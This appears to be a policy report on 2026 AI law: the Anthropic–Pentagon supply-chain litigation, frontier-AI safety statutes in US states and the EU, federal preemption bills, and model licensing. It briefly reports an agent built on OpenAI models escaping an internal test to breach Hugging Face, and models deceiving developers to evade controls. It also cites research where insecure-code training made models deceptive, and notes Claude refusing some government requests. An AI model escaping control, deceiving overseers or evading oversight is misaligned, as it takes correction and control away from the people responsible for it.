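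Neither post cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, a client note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. Agencies still obeyed at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to authorise it.

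### Two statutes and two designations

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, then wrote a four-page memo, dated 2 March, arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designations the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

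Hegseth used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed it after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. It normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond, though an agency can act first if national security makes the matter urgent.

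The statutes define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it, while section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Disputes under the two statutes also go to different courts. A supplier challenging a section 4713 order must petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California.

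| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which court ruled | Federal District Court, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| In force in late November 2026 | No | Yes |

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March 2026, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction suspending both posts and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. Her ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, opens by calling the dispute part of "an important public debate" about military AI, but she did not try to settle that debate. The Pentagon could still lawfully stop using Claude and switch to another supplier.

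Lin's final decision of 27 August reached the same result on a fuller record. Under the First Amendment, a claimant alleging retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. She found that the posts and Michael's memo themselves tied the punishment to Anthropic's rhetoric and its dealings with the press. The Pentagon had worked under the usage limits for two years, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

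The government's best reply was that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. The ultimatum supports this, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract terms and did not ask Anthropic to stop talking to journalists. Lin rejected the argument partly because the Pentagon claimed in the government's own briefs to fear that Anthropic would secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, signing on 27 February would not have prevented the designation. The breadth of the punishment also weakens the government's argument. A dispute over contract terms might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain a ban at agencies with no role in national security or an order to contractors to end unrelated business.

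She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to answer. An answer would have mattered, because Michael's main fear was based on a mistake. Anthropic cannot remotely access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. By August the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic had remote access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

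Lin found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the statute did not authorize the wider boycott. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, which was the claim closest to *Youngstown*. The president has much more control over what his agencies buy than Truman had over privately owned steel mills, and Anthropic did better with its arguments about free speech, fair procedure and the limits of a procurement statute.

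### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the Washington case, three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused on 8 April 2026 to suspend Anthropic's section 4713 designation while they considered it. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case with its docket, quotes their reasoning. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

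On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. The majority held that section 4713 does not require malice. It read "otherwise manipulate" to cover any arranging, operating or controlling of a product, and said the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, from The Vanguard USA, quotes the opinion through Anthropic's later petition. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that restricts its product on principle can pose the same kind of risk as a saboteur.

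The majority also viewed the facts differently from Lin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for them that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed the problem. Lin had described one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version. The majority considered any procedural failings harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" the decision. Lin had concluded nearly the opposite, that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding.

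Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. She would not have upheld the designation, so she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet the definition (the Clearinghouse's summary seems to be missing a "not" on this point).

The majority's reading of the statute is possible. Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary", and a court should give the change some effect. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. If "manipulate" means no more than "control", the definition could cover almost any software company that updates its product or limits its use in a licence. The ruling's factual basis is weaker still. Every developer trains its own model and could tamper with it before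 delivery, so that possibility cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed separate orders under separate statutes. A ruling that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under section 3252 does not decide whether it is a "person" who may "manipulate" software under section 4713. Congress told suppliers to challenge section 4713 orders in the D.C. Circuit, so a district judge in California cannot overturn them. The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California.

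The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made the decisions under review in the same week and for largely the same reasons, but the two courts gave opposite answers on whether he had punished Anthropic for its speech and whether he had treated it fairly. Federal courts can disagree in this way until the Supreme Court settles the question. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after that ruling, reported no further action in the California case since Lin made her injunction permanent.

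The Washington ruling matters more for contractors because they still have to keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the section 4713 order covers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers remark that the government "only had to win once". Lin's injunction protects everything outside that order, a large amount of business that includes sales to civilian agencies and a defence contractor's unrelated use of Claude. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

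On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all the court's active judges (en banc). The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That position is difficult to hold given the uncertainty that, according to CCIA's critical *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the ruling creates for other contractors, though the trade association had backed Anthropic in court.

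The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the case had not reached the Supreme Court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but a divided panel and a conflicting judgment from California make a rehearing more likely than usual.

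### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's position rests on the serious principle that an elected president, limited by the laws Congress writes, should decide what soldiers and spies may do, rather than Amodei, whom nobody elected. A supplier that forbids a lawful use makes policy for the whole country and can change that policy without asking anyone. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that a supplier able to withhold or condition vital technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander would have good reason to want a different supplier.

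Anthropic did not contest most of this. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. Elected officials can therefore decide how the military uses AI without forcing Anthropic to take part, as long as they can buy what they need elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. The argument for compulsion would be much stronger if only one company could supply a capability that the country urgently needed, and the Defense Production Act exists for roughly that case.

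A buyer can also reasonably care about trust. A general who expects a supplier to resist certain missions may not want its software near a weapon, and he should not have to prove sabotage before choosing another supplier. But if the government treats public criticism as evidence of untrustworthiness, any company that objects to a policy could lose its right to compete for federal work, and other suppliers would learn to keep quiet. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

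Lin's order sensibly allows the Pentagon to insist on its terms, refuse to buy and remove Claude from its own systems, but not to try to ruin the company's other business because the company argued in public. The D.C. Circuit majority gives more weight to military judgement in wartime, which is a legitimate concern, but its reading of section 4713 leaves a supplier little protection once an official has declared the matter urgent.

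Neither approach settles whether the military should use AI for the two things Anthropic refused. A usage policy covers one company's model, and the Pentagon can buy another company's model for the same purpose. A federal statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

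## Statutory duties on frontier developers

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the statutory duties of frontier developers come from a few American states and the European Union. These laws mostly require a developer to publish a description of how it manages extreme risks and to report serious incidents to an official. A developer that complies does not need permission to train or release a model.

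### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also occur in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people falls outside the definition, even if it harms many of them.

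Every covered developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. A developer whose annual revenue, with its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework covers topics including internal governance, incident response and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

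SB 53 also makes a large developer liable for failing to comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary safety policy into a legal obligation. But the obligation depends on what the framework says, and the developer can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer also has a reason to make few specific promises, because they are easier to break than vague ones.

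New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists their main differences from it: both allow only 72 hours for incident reports, permit penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and make large developers file ownership information with the state. Illinois also requires independent audits. SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, and by July the sponsors of a federal bill were counting it as a state statute.

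The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty can be. An agent built on OpenAI models started out in an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most people would call the breach a loss of control, but there were no reports of death or injury. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

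### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must all keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Whatever their revenue, providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

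A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet the statutory duties. Signatories write a safety framework much like the one California requires and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign, and SpaceX's AI unit signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the statutory duties and show in some other way that it does.

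| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, presumed |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Risk assessment and mitigation; framework under the code |
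| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if a threat is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
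| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, by the state's default rule | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

### Outside verification

Officials who receive a safety framework usually cannot judge its quality. Two Californian bills from 2025 tried to provide reviewers who could. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private expert bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against injury claims. AB 1405 would have regulated the quality of auditors by making them enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report their misconduct.

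SB 813's bargain would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. It would also have tempted them to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have had a commercial reason to be lenient. Illinois requires audits, so it doesn't need to offer a reward, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can still look for a lenient one.

A harder problem is that nobody yet knows how to do some of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and concluded that the framework's risk evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist". An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but whether those tests would have caught a dangerous model is a scientific question that legislation cannot settle.

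### What a breach would cost

For the hypothetical developer, with turnover of $20 billion a year, the EU's 3 per cent is $600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. A Californian penalty of $1 million is 0.005 per cent of annual turnover, or about 26 minutes' worth. If skipping a required risk assessment got a new model to market a week early and raised that week's revenue by 1 per cent, the developer would gain about $3.8 million, more than the maximum penalty for a single violation in any of the three states.

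The state maximums apply to each violation, so the totals could grow if a court counted many separate violations. The developer would still need 600 violations of California's law to match the EU maximum. The Commission can fine a provider up to that maximum only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must set the fine in proportion to the breach.

The EU's other powers probably deter more than the fine does. The Commission can tell a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine the provider for not complying. If the hypothetical developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, losing that market would cost it $5 billion a year, over eight times the maximum fine. The threat would be weaker against a company with few European customers. It would also be awkward to carry out, because European hospitals and banks that had built on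 the model would lose the model too.

In the United States, the requirement to publish a framework may matter more than the penalty. Journalists, investors and injured people can cite a published framework against the company. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which helps officials, who have little chance of discovering a breach on their own.

There has been little time for enforcement. New York's law had not taken effect by early December 2026, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. In California, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had followed the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that spots a breach can do no more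 than complain. The dispute was also about how to interpret the framework, which OpenAI had written itself.

### Federal bills and the fight over pre-emption

The technology industry and the Trump administration have tried for more than a year to stop states from writing such laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

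The order does not displace any state law. It can only direct government lawyers to argue that a particular statute conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law, and there is little federal law on frontier AI. Political pressure has worked better. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

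In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have written most of the state duties into federal law and required large developers to hire a licensed outside verifier every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this clause could pre-empt all three state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought the pre-emption made it harmful on balance.

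The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers above 10²⁶ operations into three tiers, measured over the previous 36 months:

- All of them must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish a framework, follow it, register and hire an auditor every year.
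- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports at least every six months.

The hypothetical developer would be in the top tier, along with the roughly five real companies that *Congress moves at tech pace* counts there. That commentary praises the bill for closing a loophole in the June draft, which exempted a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, but the bill closes it only partly. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on development and sold nothing would have to provide transparency and incident reports, but not a framework or an audit, because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. The state laws have the same gap.

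The bill's compute threshold is also flawed because the Commerce Department can raise it but not lower it. The bill directs officials to consider better algorithms when raising the threshold, but better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computation, which is a reason to lower it.

In other respects the bill is stronger than the state laws. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would qualify much more easily. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a failure that lasted a year could cost the hypothetical developer $365 million. That is 1.8 per cent of its turnover, much closer to the EU maximum than to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the same wording in the June draft might be more lenient than state law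 because it caps a continuing violation at $1 million a day, but that would be true only if a court found several violations of a state law on the same day.

Section 9 of the July bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. Section 9 would have left alone general laws, rules for users, laws protecting children and states' own purchasing rules.

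Trahan changed her position after the November elections, and on 19 November she released a summary of a reworked version that would pre-empt only weaker state laws, making the federal duties a minimum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

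Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of their own on the same day. Their SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with outside checks, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling". The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text of the bill. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal about testing AI models.)

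Anthropic, which is already subject to SB 53, has circulated a draft federal bill. Under the policy framework behind the draft, a company training very large models is covered if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so a well-funded laboratory could be covered even without revenue. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

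### One national rule or stricter state laws?

Matt Schruers, who runs the trade association CCIA, argues that companies need the same requirements in all 50 states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that federal pre-emption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. In a draft statute, the policy analyst Dean Ball warns that differing state rules on how frontier developers design, train and release models would burden interstate commerce and fragment safety practices.

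The compliance burden is small so far. CCIA's count includes state AI laws of every kind, but only three states have frontier laws like SB 53, and those laws are close copies that do not conflict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in immediate danger, will meet the main deadline in each state. These companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power and can afford the extra legal staff.

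A better argument for a national rule is that a developer cannot sensibly train a different model for each state. A strict California rule on training would in effect decide for everyone, including Ohio voters who have no say in California's laws. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories that can judge whether a model helps to build weapons. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's HB 286, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

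Opponents reply that Congress might abolish the state laws and put little in their place. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act arguably passes that test on the day of enactment, because it demands more than SB 53 does. It fails later, because three years is, as Fiefia put it, "a lifetime in AI". If a new danger appeared in 2028, states could not add a duty, and Congress might not act.

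A federal floor avoids this but sacrifices some uniformity. It need not create duplicate paperwork. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from an advocacy group, would deem a developer that complies with federal law to have met every equivalent or weaker state requirement, so states would add work only where they required more. Given how slowly Congress has moved, a floor is better than a ceiling, though a state could still impose a foolish rule that affected the whole country.

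Congress had passed none of this by 2 December 2026. H.R. 9925 went to committee on the day of its introduction and, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was still there in September. It dies if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January. Federal testing of new models remains voluntary under an executive order of 2 June, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

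Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would also have to. A federal ceiling looks unlikely. Ted Lieu, the incoming Democratic caucus chair and author of the AI Kill Switch Act, has said he would reject one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The most likely results are a modest federal floor or no federal law, and the state laws would stay in force either way.

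### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

SB 53 requires a large developer to state the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how it reduces the risk, but does not set the thresholds itself. A developer could comply by writing that it will release any model with less than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, explaining this clearly, and following it. The EU's code of practice also lets signatories define their own criteria for acceptable risk, although the Commission can object that those criteria don't meet the AI Act's requirements.

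It is reasonable to let developers set their own thresholds because they know their models best, the science is young, and a number fixed by law in 2025 might already be wrong. But developers also gain the most from a lenient threshold, and the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in the choice.

The FRONTIER Act goes further. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, a large developer's annual audit checks only whether it followed its framework, while a very large developer's licensed verifier judges whether its safety practices are adequate. The bill defines mitigation as adequate when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

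Suppose the hypothetical developer expects a new model to bring $40 billion of benefits, and puts the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 1 per cent. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 5 per cent the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1 per cent from 5, so the result depends on who makes the estimate. Few regulators would approve a chemical plant with a 1 per cent chance of killing a city's population, however valuable its products. The test also ignores the fact that the benefits go largely to the company and its customers while the risk falls on everyone.

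Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that the law set safety thresholds companies must meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This would take the choice away from developers, but someone would still have to decide the thresholds.

### Models that never leave the company

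A developer may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The model behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. A company can also use an unreleased model to write the code for its successor, in which case much of the risk arises before any customer sees a product.

SB 53 partly covers developers' internal use of their models. A large developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public learns much less, because developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model.

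The EU AI Act is weaker on internal use because its duties depend on a provider placing a model on the market. The Act's recitals suggest that a company's own use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A developer that uses a model only for internal research has a good argument that the duties do not yet apply to that model.

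The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use more fully. Developers would send quarterly summaries to the Commerce Department unless it agreed to another schedule, and verifiers would examine very large developers' internal use as well as their public releases. ARI also wants companies to report regularly and confidentially to the government on how far they have automated their own AI research. An American developer can now hand much of that research to an unreleased model without telling the public, and California officials will know only what the company puts in its summary.

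## Licences to train or release a model

Under SB 53 and the EU AI Act, a developer may train and release a model as long as it files the right documents and follows its own framework. A licensing law would require the developer to get permission first, however carefully it had prepared.

Duties lighter than licensing leave the decision with the developer. Under a registration rule, a company tells the government that it exists and who runs it. Under a notification rule, it reports a particular act, such as a training run due to start next month. An audit checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do. Notification comes close to licensing when a law adds a waiting period. An American drug company, for example, may start human trials 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. To sell the drug later, the company needs a licence in the full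 sense, because the drug stays off the market unless the FDA approves it.

### How a licensing scheme would work

Suppose the hypothetical developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under a fairly complete licensing law, the process would go like this:

1. The planned run exceeds a threshold in the statute, say 10²⁶ operations, which triggers a duty to apply before training starts.
2. The developer files an application that names the people who control the company, the data centre, the amount of computation and the capabilities it expects.
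3. It supplies evidence, usually as a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not cause certain listed harms. The model does not exist yet, so the evidence comes from smaller models, forecasts and inspections of the site's security.
4. The agency decides by a fixed deadline, against published standards, and gives written reasons if it refuses.
5. The agency attaches conditions. The developer might have to pause for tests at set points in the run, keep the weights in a secure facility and apply again before release.
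6. The licence expires after, say, two years or a major change to the model, and the developer must renew it with new evidence.
7. The agency can revoke the licence if the developer breaks a condition or new tests reveal a danger, normally after a hearing.
8. The developer can appeal to a court against a refusal, a condition or a revocation.

In June 2026 the US government exercised something close to a licensing power with almost none of these steps. The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licence. Ten days later the government used export-control powers to tell Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for all customers, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make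 us all safer*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the industry had no warning that export-control powers might apply.

Later that month OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress used almost the same phrase.

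Developers had no form to file, no published standard to meet and no deadline to hold officials to. The government's worry was serious, though. The White House had earlier told Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi responded that defenders badly needed a head start on cyber attackers, and that requiring permission could be right if the government did it well. A government without a licensing law may still block a model that frightens it, but it will have to improvise the procedure.

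### What the licence could cover

| Licence for | Nearest equivalent for drugs | Nearest equivalent for nuclear power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Permission to start human trials | Construction permit | Officials must judge a model that does not exist |
| A release | Approval to sell the drug | Operating licence | Comes too late to prevent theft or dangerous internal use |
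| A data centre | Approval of the factory | Licence to hold nuclear material | Shows little about what the chips compute |
| A company | Licence to act as a wholesaler | Check on the operator's finances and competence | One decision covers many different models |

Licensing is less reliable for AI models than for drugs. A drug company tests a pill on hundreds or thousands of patients, and the pill does roughly the same thing in each of them. A model's behaviour depends on what its users ask, and customers can connect it to new tools long after the tests. Nuclear reactors are also easier to keep under licence, because inspectors can return to them, whereas nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

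*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of AI licensing, also compares AI with aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, the manufacturer's ability to produce copies of it. Copying a model takes no factory, so the second approval has no obvious counterpart in AI. But the drug, nuclear and aviation schemes all have at least two stages, which suggests that a single licence for AI would come either too early or too late.

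### Is the case for licensing sound?

The argument for licensing depends on four claims, which are not equally convincing: that some harms are too large to compensate for later, that a regulator can recognise danger in advance, that computing power is a usable trigger for requiring a licence, and that the benefits outweigh the delay and the protection licensing gives established companies.

It is hard to deny that damages are an inadequate remedy for the worst harms, since a developer cannot pay more than it owns and no award brings back the dead. This is a reason for the law to act before the harm, but a duty to test, backed by a power to stop the release, would also do that. A licence adds most where the act cannot be undone. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos at short notice because it still controlled access to them, whereas a developer that has published its model's weights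 cannot switch off the copies other people hold.

It is much less certain that a regulator can recognise danger in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that some of the evaluation methods needed for OpenAI's proposed framework do not yet exist, and a licensing agency would face the same problem. Training can also change a model in ways that nobody is looking for. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. An agency that tested only the models' coding would have missed this.

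Poor tests can still be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the agency's tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. The agency would refuse 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and license four dangerous ones. If each mistaken refusal cost society $1 billion, the benefits of licensing would exceed that cost if each dangerous model refused would otherwise have done more than about $6 billion of damage, which is a low figure for a catastrophe. This calculation leaves out the harm done if people trust the four licensed dangerous models more because the government approved them.

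Computing power works for a while as the trigger for requiring a licence. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) argue in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that effective regulation needs some control over data, algorithms and computing power, and that controlling AI through computing power may be necessary but will not be easy.

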